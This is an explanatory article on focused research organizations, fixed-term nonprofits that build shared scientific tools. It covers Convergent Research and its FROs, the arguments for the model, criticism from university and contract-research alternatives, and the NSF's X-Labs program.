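# Focused research organizations and their possible use for AI alignment tools

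## What a focused research organization is

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit that exists for a fixed period to build one specified research tool, dataset or platform with a full-time team. It is roughly the size of a startup and works like one, but it builds for public use. E11 Bio, one of the earliest FROs, is developing an imaging system that should cut the cost of mapping a brain's wiring a hundredfold. When an FRO finishes its job, or its money runs out, it closes or turns into something else.

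Convergent Research, a US nonprofit founded in 2021, is the parent organization of most existing FROs. The early ones worked mainly in biology and neuroscience. More recently, the FRO model has drawn interest from people concerned with AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability, the part of that work that studies what happens inside a trained AI model, needs instruments much as biology needs microscopes. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) lists the control of AI systems among the problems for which Convergent was considering new FROs.

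### The defining features

Convergent Research's *About Focused Research Organizations* starts its definition of an FRO with the goal. An FRO sets quantifiable milestones before it begins. Each milestone is a technical result, usually with a number and a date, that funders and managers use to judge progress. The team may change its strategy, but the goal stays fixed.

What it builds should close a capability gap: a missing tool, dataset or method that holds back many researchers in a field. DNA sequencing shows what closing one can do. Over two decades the cost of reading a million base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and whole lines of research followed, some of which the early sequencers never anticipated. (No FRO had a hand in this. Marblestone and his co-authors credit a lucky mixture of the Human Genome Project, academic discovery and industry.)

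The product should also be a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and it is hard to exclude anyone, so a seller recovers little of its value. An open dataset is close to a pure public good. An FRO may still license its technology to companies when that spreads it further, but under Convergent's terms academics and nonprofits can still use it for research for free.

Marblestone and colleagues describe a focused research organization as having 10 to 30 full-time employees and a budget of $20–50 million over three to seven years. A team of 20 with $35 million for five years would have $7 million a year, or $350,000 per employee, to cover salaries, laboratories and equipment. That budget would be large for a university group but far smaller than a particle accelerator needs.

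These limits are less strict than they seem. In the Federation of American Scientists interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Sam Rodriques, who helped invent the model, treats the five-year term as a guideline. He is fine with a mission that takes three years or seven, or one that needs three separate projects. But an organization with three projects and a flexible end date starts to resemble an ordinary research institute.

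The proposals that Convergent turns away are perhaps a better guide to the concept than the numbers. It does not want an existing lab's program with a bigger budget, a startup idea with charitable funding, or twenty brilliant people brought together to each do their own research. It also warns founders against attacking a field's biggest intellectual problem directly, since the useful thing to build is often unglamorous infrastructure that would help everyone else attack it.

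### How it differs from other research institutions

University labs are good at open-ended discovery and at training scientists, and most research belongs in them. They are less good at employing a dozen engineers at industry wages on work that yields few papers. Startups get small teams to build fast and can draw on far more money from venture capital than philanthropy has for science, but their investors will want a product to sell. National laboratories can take on projects with very large capital costs, but Convergent complains that they respond slowly to new opportunities and that a scientist with a good idea must first get a large bureaucracy to act.

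In an ARPA-style program, named after the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one program manager funds several teams, which stay at their own universities and companies and each work on a piece of the problem. This suits ideas on which experts disagree, because the manager doesn't have to persuade a committee, and it brings in people who would never move to a new employer. An FRO employs its whole team directly, under one chief executive. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) makes the same distinction, describing an FRO as concentrating effort on a bottleneck instead of distributing funding. An FRO can also take up what an ARPA program has shown to be possible.

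Convergent's rule is that if any of these institutions could do a project without badly distorting it, that institution should. The rule is sensible, since starting an organization takes a lot of work, but it is hard to apply because applying it means guessing what a lab or a company would have done if nobody had founded the FRO.

### Origin

The idea came out of brain mapping. Adam Marblestone joined Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT as a research scientist in 2014, where he discussed the problems of large neuroscience projects with two doctoral students, Andrew Payne and Sam Rodriques (MIT, 2025). All three had tried to start such projects, and they concluded that hardly anyone would fund a medium-sized engineering team to build scientific infrastructure and give it away. Rodriques made the case for a new kind of organization in the last chapter of his 2019 thesis. The following year Marblestone,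 on a fellowship at FAS, interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and heard of similar gaps.

The resulting policy memo, *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, September 2020), proposed that the next US administration create 16 FROs, four a year, for about $1 billion. Each would receive $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. A risk-tolerant program manager could select them instead of a committee of peer reviewers. They would close on schedule, and the government would renew one only in exceptional cases, if an extension promised as much as the original investment had.

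Some similar centers already existed. Rodriques and Marblestone pointed to five quantum-information centers that the National Quantum Initiative Act had placed inside national laboratories, at $25 million a year each. But setting up any such center took an act of Congress, and they wanted a standing program that could create one without new legislation.

Philanthropists acted before the government did. Schmidt Futures (2021), the philanthropic venture of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced Convergent Research that October as the first initiative of its new network. Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded it, and MIT also lists Tom Kalil, a former US technology official who had worked with Marblestone on the idea, as a founder. Two FROs started the same year: E11 Bio, headed by Payne, and Cultivarium, which makes little-studied microbes easier to grow and engineer. In late 2025, the National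 Science Foundation announced the first federal program on the scale proposed in the 2020 memo, a pilot of up to $1 billion for independent research organizations.

### The life of an FRO

The process begins with a search for gaps, which Convergent calls roadmapping. Its staff ask scientists structured questions about what their fields lack, run workshops, commission white papers and accept unsolicited ideas. A workshop and the resulting white paper cost about $60,000. Much of the work is persuading scientists to sketch an organization, because they are busy and have little reason to plan a $30 million project that nobody has offered to fund. Marblestone and his co-authors estimate that 100 to 200 gaps across the sciences would suit an FRO, but they call the figure early and don't show how they derived it.

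Next, a founding team usually submits a proposal of a few pages, which Convergent's staff discuss with specialists and with the team. In the UK, Convergent and ARIA tried a more organized process. They issued an open call, read nearly 100 applications, and took five teams into a six-month residency to develop their plans, one of them for hardware that would help govern the use of AI. The process produced two organizations. Convergent also asks experts about a project's dangers, and it has dropped three or four candidates because the possible harm looked too great.

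Convergent funds FROs with donors' money rather than its own. It first looks for a donor in its network who likes the idea. Without one, the idea goes no further, even if experts admire it. Once Convergent finds a donor, it helps the team write the full technical proposal, including milestones and a plan for handing over the results, and outside experts review it. A gift of $10 million or more can anchor a new FRO. Smaller donors can join at $1 million and may make their money conditional on progress.

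Once it has money, the team hires people and starts building. Some of its goals are go/no-go points, which are tests set in advance that end or redirect the project if it fails them. Others are as small as having a lab manager start by the end of the quarter. An FRO may also save time by using technology from other organizations. Forest Neurotech, which develops ultrasound devices for the brain, got early access to a company's ultrasound chip, which Convergent estimates saved months of work.

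An FRO should start releasing its product well before the organization's end. Depending on the product, it may publish data and code, send out reagents, or teach other labs its methods. Most FROs post preprints because journals are too slow for them. Marblestone and his colleagues came to see release as product development. A working prototype changes little in a field if nobody adopts it, so each FRO recruits an "impact committee" of outside experts to help it find users.

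The last stage is the transition, which determines what happens to the tools and staff when the funded period ends. Convergent classifies the outcomes by web suffix: a ".org" is a lasting foundation, a ".gov" a publicly supported service, and a ".com" a business. A tool may also become part of a larger project elsewhere. For example, a brain-mapping method might join a national effort to map neural connections. Marblestone told FAS that by late 2025 a small number of FROs had become new nonprofits and the first major commercial spinouts were close.

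### Convergent Research as parent

The founders of an FRO run it, but Convergent stays involved throughout, in a role its staff call "mission control." It sits on the boards of its FROs, deals with funders on their behalf, does some of their human resources work, and helps them transfer technology. It also introduces them to vendors and to one another. Because many founders have never managed a growing staff, Convergent advises them to take on executive coaches and to hire people with industry experience early. When a project goes badly, it can press the team on its most important milestones, support a change of plan, or guide a leadership reshuffle.

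Convergent claims no ownership of the FRO model and encourages others to copy it. Bind Research, a British FRO that works on drugs for proteins without a stable shape, began with support from a UK government program. But in autumn 2025, Marblestone and his co-authors knew of no organization besides Convergent dedicated to creating FROs. The model is therefore hard to distinguish from Convergent, and most public information about either comes from Convergent or its founders. Outside study has barely begun. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) describes a project on the model's promise for Britain, but Convergent's UK arm is helping to run it.

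Marblestone will step down as chief executive of the parent organization, Convergent Research, on December 1, 2026, and stay on as an adviser, according to its *A mission control for frontier technology*.

### Present scale

Counts of FROs differ with the date and with who is counting. MIT put Convergent's total at ten in June 2025. The table that Marblestone and his colleagues printed that autumn has nine, without CHI-FRO, which does appear among the ten US organizations in Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organizations*, a list from April 2026. On April 21 of that year Convergent Research announced the two from the UK residency, Meridial and Echo Labs, which made twelve:

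| Organization | What it set out to build |
|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Cheaper maps of brain wiring |
| Cultivarium | Tools to grow and engineer neglected microbes |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Protein analysis of single cells at a hundredth of the cost |
| Lean FRO | Software in which a computer can check mathematical proofs |
| [C]Worthy | Models of how much carbon the ocean can be made to absorb |
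| EvE Bio | A map of which human proteins existing drugs act on |
| Forest Neurotech (later Arbor Neuroscience) | Ultrasound that images and alters brain activity |
| Imprint | Methods to read past disease from immune memory cells |
| Dragonfly | A telescope for very faint matter in the universe |
| CHI-FRO | Models of the human mind that run on a computer |
| Meridial (UK) | A microscope platform that follows synapses in living animals |
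| Echo Labs (UK) | Data and models to forecast the condition of ecosystems |

Public lists in November 2026 have fifteen names because they add three newer ones, Atlas Ignota, Melody and Oath. All of these totals exclude Bind Research because Convergent did not launch it.

Convergent Research's *About us*, as of August 2026, reports almost $400 million in funding from more than 30 individuals and institutions since 2021. Divided evenly among twelve organizations, that is about $33 million each, which is near the middle of the stated range and a little more than half the average in the 2020 plan. The actual shares vary. ARIA initially awarded £14 million to Meridial and £7 million to Echo Labs, and the Echo Labs award is far below the stated minimum of $20 million for an FRO.

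E11 Bio and Cultivarium are now about five years old, the age at which an FRO would normally close. Marblestone told MIT that people should judge FROs over a period closer to ten years, by their tools and the companies, partnerships and larger programs that grow out of them.

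## The case for the model

The case for FROs works by elimination. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, in *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, argued that academia, venture capitalists and government labs all pass over certain mid-scale projects. Written out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Some tools would speed up a whole field.
2. Some of those tools take a coordinated engineering team several years to build.
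3. Universities reward individual papers and training, so they rarely keep such a team.
4. Companies cannot recover the value of a tool that they share openly.
5. Agencies that coordinate scattered teams do not create a single one.
6. So somebody has to set up an organization for the purpose.

### Tools that serve a whole field

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Marblestone compared the missing tools to small versions of the Hubble Space Telescope. Putting a large mirror and a digital camera into orbit improved the work of astronomers across the field, though it was not itself a discovery. Cheap DNA sequencing did as much for biology. Marblestone told FAS that founders should aim to be as disruptive as sequencing was, or as the ImageNet dataset was for deep learning.

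These cases show that such tools exist. They are much weaker evidence of how often a proposed tool turns out this way, because people are far more likely to remember Hubble than an instrument that few people used.

The more a tool's parts depend on one another, the more it needs a team to build it. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Science is learning from start-ups* (2023), Marblestone described the planning of E11 Bio's brain-mapping system, which marks each neuron with a molecular color code. The team had to work out how many different proteins the code needs, how to make neurons produce them, and which chemistry and microscopes could then read the result. This planning took most of a year, before the organization had started. A change to the protein labels can force a change to the microscope, so the work does not divide neatly into separate theses.

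Biologists do most of their engineering on a few familiar microbes, such as *E. coli* and yeast, because nobody knows what to feed most other species or how to get DNA across their cell membranes. A researcher with a grant to study one unusual microbe can't spend years working out these basic methods. Cultivarium is building robotic systems that try many conditions quickly, in the hope of finding methods for many species.

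### What universities reward

Marblestone argued on Clearer Thinking that since roughly the 1960s, funders have mainly supported one kind of project, in which a professor wins a grant large enough to pay for some graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and the group publishes papers. Each student needs a thesis, and each postdoc wants to be first author on a subject of their own. The lab therefore divides its work to suit several careers, whereas an engineering firm would choose whom to hire based on what the product required.

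The evidence that university labs leave important tools unbuilt comes mostly from interviews. According to *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, Convergent's team interviewed hundreds of people about the research they would pursue without structural obstacles. Marblestone (2025), in *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping*, advises organizers of such discussions to look for experts frustrated by systemic barriers and ask which problems they would target if money and coordination were no limit. This is a good way to collect ideas, but it can't show how common the frustration is, because the organizers look for frustrated people and almost any scientist can name something to build with unlimited money.

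In their 2025 field notes, Marblestone and colleagues credit government-funded and endowed research centers with many crucial tools. But they argue that these centers, even with plenty of money, cannot quickly assemble an interdisciplinary engineering team when someone notices a new gap.

### What companies can recover

A valuable tool may still be a bad business. Suppose a tool costs $40 million to build and saves each of 400 labs $100,000 a year for ten years. The labs save $400 million in total, ten times the cost. If a company builds the tool and captures a tenth of the savings, it earns $4 million a year and takes ten years to recover its $40 million.

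Money that arrives years from now is worth less than money today, so the company has really made a loss. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the ten payments are worth about $25 million at the start. The company would have to capture about a sixth of the savings to break even, assuming the tool is ready on the first day. If the tool took five years to build, the payments would be worth even less.

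Together, the labs could pay for the tool with one year's savings. But each lab would be better off if the other 399 paid, since it could use an open tool whether or not it contributed.

The result depends heavily on the share the company captures. If it could charge every lab $50,000 a year, it would take in $20 million annually and recover its outlay in two years, ignoring running costs. In that case, no nonprofit would be necessary. A company that gives the tool away can't charge labs, because they have no reason to pay for what they can copy. The company could instead keep the tool closed and charge for access, but then any lab that would save less than the price would go without. So the argument applies to tools that are worth much more to science open than closed, and anyone proposing a focused research organization has to show that their tool is one of them.

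Marblestone conceded some of this when the host of Clearer Thinking asked why Cultivarium was not a startup. He said that parts of its work could suit one, and that Ginkgo Bioworks had grown into a large company by engineering microbes for others. But Ginkgo, which had early support from DARPA, works mostly with the familiar species. Cultivarium wants any scientist to be able to use its recipes, and publishing them gives away most of what a company could sell.

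His example from fusion energy is stronger, because private investors have put billions of dollars into companies that build reactors. Fusion gives off neutrons that can badly damage a reactor's walls, and researchers need a source of similar neutrons to test wall materials properly. Such a source would help many fusion companies at once but would not by itself bring an investor the usual return. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mid-scale science* compares it to the wind tunnels that the US government funded in the 1930s, which helped the whole aircraft industry. The comparison supports public money for shared equipment, but it does not show that the money has to go to a new kind of nonprofit.

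The $40 million in the example is also far more than an ordinary research grant. Over five years it comes to $8 million a year. Rodriques and Marblestone estimated in 2020 that $5–15 million a year is roughly ten typical academic grants, which makes one grant worth $0.5–1.5 million a year. By that estimate, the tool would cost as much as 5 to 16 grants for as long as the project lasted. A professor could not build it on one grant, and a funder who pays for it gives up a good deal of ordinary research.

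### What agencies coordinate

Government could pay for what the market leaves out, and it already funds a great deal of science, but Rodriques and Marblestone objected to how it does so. They wrote that, except in defense, most government-funded research is done by external collaborations of university labs and companies, including research funded by ARPA-style agencies. Each participant still has its own reasons for taking part.

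Governments sometimes create a single large project, such as the Human Genome Project or the particle accelerators at CERN. On Clearer Thinking, Marblestone estimated that a given field gets one of these per decade at most. A billion-dollar project needs near-consensus in its field, and a scientist with a good idea might spend a career lobbying for one and fail. A project costing in the low tens of millions can go ahead once a few donors agree to fund it, perhaps within a year or two.

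But agencies can do this. In the same interview, Marblestone said that ARPA agencies can already run projects of the right size and deliberateness. They would only also have to form one new team that works on one thing for five or six years. The National Science Foundation's pilot suggests that some agencies are beginning to change their habits. If they do, science will still need dedicated teams, but philanthropy may not have to create them.

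The premises therefore support only the claim that nobody else was likely to produce the FROs' public goods soon. Convergent Research goes further, describing its FROs as delivering public goods "that would not be produced any other way." In ARIA's announcement of the British FROs, Anastasia Gamick said that progress often slows for lack of institutions that can turn ideas into shared capabilities. Eric Braverman, who headed Schmidt Futures when it backed the first FROs, made the most cautious case, that a funder can choose the model without believing that the existing ones are faulty.

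### The tech tree

The argument, even if it is right, does not tell a funder which tool to build first, so proponents borrow the "tech tree" from strategy games, a diagram in which each invention unlocks others. Basic capabilities near the trunk lead to many more inventions than those near the tips of the branches, and Marblestone and colleagues want FROs to work near the trunk. In his guide to roadmapping, Marblestone uses dominoes to make the same point, that a funder should care more about how many others will fall than about how novel or interesting the first one is.

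Mathematics was an early test of this reasoning. Convergent's staff suspected that better mathematical infrastructure would have a wide reach because so much of science depends on mathematics. Their search led them to Lean, a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. Marblestone said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had thought mathematicians needed only whiteboards. Lean later became important for AI systems that prove theorems, and it may help programmers prove that software is secure.

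The tech tree also fits the argument about companies. A tool near the trunk has many users with little in common, and nobody may have thought of its most valuable use yet, so a seller would struggle to know whom to charge. Efforts to cross the "valley of death" between laboratory and market differ because they usually have an intended product and customer.

The tech tree is much easier to draw in hindsight. Early developers of DNA sequencing did not foresee many of its uses, so a panel that ranked tools by their foreseeable uses could have rated it too low. Marblestone similarly thinks that a technical roadmap to human-level play at Go would have been hard to draw in advance, because nobody knew what a solution would need. He is more confident in roadmaps where physics sets clear limits, as it does on recording the activity of a whole mouse brain. The tech tree can help a funder compare candidates,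 but its authors offer it as a hypothesis, and a tool's high position on it is still a guess.

### How many gaps there are

Whether the model needs permanent institutional support depends on the number of gaps. If there were only ten, donors or legislators could deal with them one at a time. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that there are 100 to 200, "many more than Convergent can support," and use the figure to argue for new funding mechanisms, including partnerships with government. On that estimate, the ten FROs that Convergent had launched by late 2025 address between 5 and 10 percent of the gaps.

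The estimate comes from Convergent Research's early roadmapping. The main public product of that work is the Gap Map, a database released in April 2025 that lists gaps in research alongside the "foundational capabilities" that might fill them. Convergent compiled it from hundreds of conversations across 20 fields, and warns that it is neither a comprehensive survey nor a prioritized plan. Convergent hopes to add information on the urgency or likely impact of each gap later.

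Counting the entries in Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0* would not confirm the estimate, because many of them are things no FRO could build. The list includes projects that plainly suit an FRO, such as a map of which drugs act on which proteins and platforms for adapting new microbes, but it also includes progressive taxes on AI revenue, cryosleep for travel beyond the solar system, and new grant programs for scientists. Two careful people could easily disagree about which entries count and arrive at different totals.

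Marblestone has openly acknowledged that the numbers are loose. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast what had surprised him about the Gap Map, he said that it came to a few hundred capabilities, which would cost only a few billion dollars if each were a startup-sized project. Then he added, "Maybe we assumed that, and that's what we got." The interviewers were looking for projects of about that size, so it is unsurprising that they found them. The notes to his interview on the podcast 632nm put the cost of closing the gaps at tens of billions of dollars. At the usual $20–50 million each, 100 to 200 FROs would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion.

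An outside group could test the estimate by having several reviewers judge separately which entries on the published list suit an FRO, then checking how far they agree. It could also interview other scientists in the same fields and count how many of the gaps they named were already on the list. If most were new, the true number would be well above 200. Even a good count would go out of date, since each new tool makes other projects possible. For now, the figure is an informed guess by people who have talked to many scientists and also want to launch more FROs.

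### What the proponents rule out

Proponents are stricter about which projects should become FROs than about how many FROs there should be in total. Marblestone and colleagues believe that most scientific work does not need an FRO. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Marblestone defended small-scale research, in which each student follows a different direction and some find things nobody was looking for. A large team with a fixed goal is often bad at that kind of creativity.

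Convergent's rule is to leave to existing institutions whatever they can do, and the short test he gave FAS for an FRO-shaped problem makes that rule more precise. A project probably isn't an FRO if an existing institution could do it with more money, or if it is too broad. A founder should be able to say what the team will build, why it would be far better than anything available, and how it would come into wide use. Plans to "work on Alzheimer's", to investigate a question, or to form a strong collaboration would fail immediately. A plan to map every connection in a mouse brain for a large but reasonable sum is at least specific enough to assess.

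The part of the test about money is harder to apply than it looks. A university given $40 million could hire twenty engineers, so in one sense nearly any FRO could be a university project with a bigger budget. Proponents would reply that the university's reward system would soon pull those engineers back toward separate papers. That may be true, but the test then assumes a claim about universities that rests mainly on interviews. A funder who doubts that claim will find far fewer than 100 projects that pass.

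## The case against the model

Little criticism of focused research organizations (FROs) has been published. Most of it dates from 2026, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its program for independent research organizations under the name X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over ten years. The critics object more to the government's plan than to the FROs that philanthropists fund. The people who have described alternatives in most detail tend to like FROs, so several of the objections have no single author and have to be pieced together from different people's remarks.

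They all concern whether science needs a new kind of organization or only needs to pay the existing ones differently.

### Universities that employ engineers

Critics can accept that university labs rarely keep an engineering team together but blame this on grants. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, which represents more than 108 universities, laboratories and other research bodies, roughly argued this in its comments to the NSF (CASC, 2026). It agreed that it is hard to support long-lived software and permanent engineering jobs with ordinary grants. But it said many teams at universities and national labs already work informally as "labs" and lack only stable, flexible funding, and it wanted such teams to be eligible. CASC's members would stand to receive the money, but if they are right, the simplest remedy is a longer grant that pays engineers' salaries.

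Carnegie Mellon University did something like this in the 1980s, according to Good Science Project's *A Scrappy Complement to FROs*, by Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research organizations. The university's Robotics Institute hired engineers and project managers on a track that could lead to tenure, and they ran projects instead of teaching. Chuck Thorpe, who managed early work on self-driving vehicles there, remembered Raj Reddy telling him, "I don't care how many papers you write." The goal was to get the vehicle moving down the road. Graduate students still needed theses, so each took one component to improve, and a manager might put several students on a risky component in the hope that one would succeed. In 1988, one student built a steering system from a neural network. Seven years later, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle crossed the country, driving itself 98.5 percent of the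 way.

This case counts against the view that a university must eventually pull its engineers back toward papers. Proponents can answer that it was exceptional. Universities have had large center grants for decades, and according to *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, the main federal ones have mostly produced loose collaborations of professors rather than unified teams. This is better evidence than interviews with frustrated scientists because it concerns what universities did when they had the money. It isn't decisive, since the agencies could have required a single full-time team as a condition of the grant. Thorpe also depended heavily on one senior person, who promised to defend and promote him. A less sympathetic successor could have withdrawn that protection.

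The NSF has largely sided with the proponents. Jennifer Woods, who helps university researchers prepare grant proposals, explained in Heterodox STEM's *The Institute for Progress and Science Funding* that a university may lead the planning phase but must then spin the lab out as an independent organization, with everyone on the team becoming its full-time employee. Smith (2026) reported in *NSF Unveils $1.5B X-Labs Program to Accelerate Breakthrough Science, Quantum Innovation* that the agency expects teams to make decisions "in days not weeks" and to control their own staffing, partnerships and intellectual property. These are reasonable aims, but under these rules the program will have no university-run labs to compare with the independent ones, so it can't show whether independence was necessary.

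### What a university-run E11 Bio would have lacked

Proposals for FROs sometimes compare them with too weak an alternative. One proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' collection, to measure how each neuron in a small worm responds to its inputs, argues that the work is too big for a single academic lab. The strongest alternative is a university center with the same budget as the FRO.

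With $35 million from a donor, MIT could have run the project to build E11 Bio's brain-mapping system without creating a new kind of institution. It already had buildings, microscopes and neuroscientists close by. It could have hired engineers, offered them careers like those at Carnegie Mellon, and put one manager in charge of the whole system.

Students would have been harder to include than they were at Carnegie Mellon, which could give each student a component because the components were easy to integrate into the vehicle. E11 Bio's parts are less separable, so the chemists' work might make much of a student's two years on the microscope useless. An employee could tolerate that, but it would be bad for a thesis. MIT could have used only staff, but it would also have had to exempt the project from some of its usual rules on hiring and intellectual property, and the result would have been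 very like an FRO on campus.

So the university version would mainly have lacked exemptions from the university's usual practices. We can't know whether MIT would have granted them and kept granting them for five years, because the money never came. This uncertainty supports the critics more than proponents usually admit. The FRO's inventors had run into a shortage of funding for mid-sized engineering teams, which doesn't show that a university would have wasted the funding. The new form may have helped chiefly by attracting donors who would not have given the same money to a university.

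### Starting from nothing

A new organization has no payroll office, lawyers, lease or equipment, and it must hire nearly everyone at once. If an FRO with a five-year term spends its first six months setting up, it loses a tenth of its time. A university would already have most of what the FRO has to acquire. Critics have seldom spelled out this objection.

Some older nonprofits have made a related case for themselves. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a nationwide network of affiliated research nonprofits inside its hospital system. Their association told the NSF that this existing infrastructure already supports research aimed at practical outcomes (Stout, 2026, *NAVREF Submits Comments to NSF on Tech Labs Initiative*). These nonprofits would not need to start from scratch.

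Part of the reply is that university infrastructure isn't free either. Daniel Correa, chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), writes in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* that research universities run on a "fraying cross-subsidy model" that has hidden the real price of research. A fair comparison would count those subsidies.

FROs also avoid building some things themselves. [C]Worthy relied on an established climate-data nonprofit to package and distribute its ocean carbon models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* suggests that independent labs subcontract with universities for expensive equipment. Marblestone and colleagues report that hiring has gone better than the founders feared, although FROs struggle to match what large technology companies pay the best-paid specialists. Marblestone and colleagues are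 also looking for ways to start a project with just enough money to find out whether a full-sized FRO is practical, which would limit the loss when it isn't.

The most important reply is that Convergent Research does some of this work for each new FRO. That weakens the objection about setup costs, but it also strengthens the critics' case in one way, because Convergent is a permanent institution supporting a series of temporary teams. If temporary teams do better with that support, a university or national laboratory willing to relax its rules could perhaps provide it.

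### Contract research firms

Gilliam is mainly interested in contract research firms, which sell research and engineering to several clients and continue after any one project ends. His model is Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), which two MIT professors started in the 1940s to take on acoustics jobs too large for their own labs.

In the late 1950s BBN hired J.C.R. Licklider, a professor who wanted people to work with computers in real time instead of submitting jobs and waiting. The firm bought him a $30,000 computer and then a $150,000 one, and he and one of the founders went to Washington to find contracts that would use it. A study of future libraries let his group explore question-answering systems. A contract to computerize hospital administration, worth about $10 million over three years in today's money, paid for the dull work of reducing errors, installing terminals and training doctors.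 By the time the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) wanted a computer network in the late 1960s, BBN had spent years on related problems. It delivered the first four nodes of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, within a year and on budget.

An FRO with a five-year term would probably have closed before that contract came up. A firm can also start small and learn from its users what to build. Gilliam puts the cost of an FRO at $20–100 million and thinks many contract firms could start with about a tenth of the upfront capital. Some would need a seed grant in the low millions, and a few could start without one. A donor could seed 17 firms at $2 million each for the price of one $35 million FRO.

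But the firms would then need clients, which severely limits the idea. No single lab has a reason to commission the $40 million tool from the earlier example, even though 400 labs would use it. An agency or foundation has to pay on behalf of them all, just as it would for an FRO. The firm may fail between contracts, or it may take whatever work pays and abandon its original purpose. Gilliam says all this himself, and he advises anyone who can raise the money for an FRO to do that instead. His examples also have the same weakness as the Hubble Space Telescope example in the case for FROs, because successes like BBN are better remembered than firms that ran out of contracts.

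Marblestone, who commented on a draft of the Good Science Project piece, has given an example of where the line between FROs and contract firms might fall. If neuroscientists need one complex new microchip, an FRO could build it. If they need many simpler chips for different purposes, Gilliam argues, a contract firm would suit them better. Of the existing FROs, EvE Bio looks the easiest for a contract firm to have replaced, because a client could have specified in advance which drugs to test against which proteins. E11 Bio's work would have been much harder to put into a contract, because nobody knew at the start which combination of labels and microscopes would work.

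### Open-ended institutes and other independent labs

A scientist at an FRO who notices something odd may have to ignore it to reach the next milestone, even though it may be worth more than the milestone. An open-ended institute instead gives good researchers a broad problem and several years of funding, and lets them follow what they find.

The inventors of the FRO accept that it is only one kind of independent lab. Rodriques told FAS that FROs are "one sub-type of this menagerie" of labs, which differ in size and in how closely they follow a plan. He co-founded FutureHouse, an independent lab that he doesn't consider a typical FRO. The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the X-Labs idea, drew a similar distinction in *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*. It proposed 25 independent labs, with separate awards for basic-science institutes and for nonprofits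 that build tools. The tool-building nonprofits closely resemble FROs.

| Kind of organization | Example | Main difference from an FRO |
|---|---|---|
| University institute with staff engineers | Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute | Offers engineers tenure and trains students |
| Contract research firm | BBN | Serves several clients and outlives each project |
| Open-ended institute | Arc Institute | Pursues a broad area without one specified product |
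| Industrial lab for public goods | Speculative Technologies | Covers a whole field, materials and manufacturing |

Someone can agree with most of the case for FROs and still start a different kind of organization. Ben Reinhardt, who runs Speculative Technologies, sees nearly the same problem as Marblestone. His Institute for Progress biography describes work that is too research-heavy for startups and too engineering-heavy for universities. He responded by trying to build a private version of ARPA, and in Lux Capital's *The Orthogonal Bet* he called his organization an industrial lab for public goods.

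The record of the other independent labs is sometimes used to support FROs, but it should be used carefully. Watney points out in *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* that some of the best-known AI systems for science did not come from ordinary grants. The Arc Institute developed Evo 2, DeepMind produced AlphaFold, and Google built GNoME. None of these developers was an FRO, and two were companies, which supposedly neglect this kind of work. The examples show what well-funded teams outside universities can do, but they provide little evidence about whether such a team needs a fixed product and an end date.

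Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, made the most prominent case against the whole group in a 2026 essay in *Science*. He agrees that grants are bureaucratic and conservative, but he expects institutes with block funding to develop hierarchies and patronage of their own, whereas a scientist with a grant can move to another university or apply to another funder. This objection is stronger against permanent institutes than against FROs, since an FRO that closes on time has little chance to entrench itself. But while an FRO operates, its scientists depend on one chief executive and a few donors.

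*Building Science Under Real Constraints*, which draws on the experience of building an FRO, argues that the model suits certain problems and that no single type of organization should dominate. Strange Loop Canon's *On Minotaurs And Free Science* asks whether FROs and similar bodies fill a lasting niche or are hybrids that older institutions will outcompete. If universities learned to run such teams well, FROs might become unnecessary, and science would be no worse off.

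### What the same money could buy

A funder who gives $35 million to one team could instead fund about 5 to 14 ordinary grants over five years. Those grants would spread the risk over unrelated ideas and train students, which an FRO mostly doesn't do. *Team Science needs Teamwork* proposes placing graduate students and postdocs in independent labs full-time while their tuition still goes to the university. That could replace some of the lost training, though it would bring back the problem of the thesis.

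The argument became heated when public money was involved. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called X-Labs a "terrible idea" in Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*. The magazine reported fears that the NSF could cut its existing directorates by as much as 30 percent to pay for the initiative, but also that critics did not object to the concept. Lane objected that the administration wanted to cut basic research to fund an experiment.

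The program looks too small to be the main threat. Spread evenly, $1.5 billion over ten years is $150 million a year, a little under 2 percent of the NSF's current budget of $8.75 billion. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’* reports that the agency made about 8,800 new research grants in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 11,000 the year before. That drop of a fifth came before X-Labs opened, so X-Labs spending can't have caused it. Correa also insists that the money comes from the budget of the NSF's technology directorate and not from the others. Still, scientists who have just lost grants are unlikely to find that reassuring, and the directorate could have spent the money on something else.

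Philanthropic FROs involve even smaller sums. Convergent's nearly $400 million since 2021 averages about $80 million a year, less than 1 percent of the NSF's budget. Nobody knows how much of that money would otherwise have gone to research.

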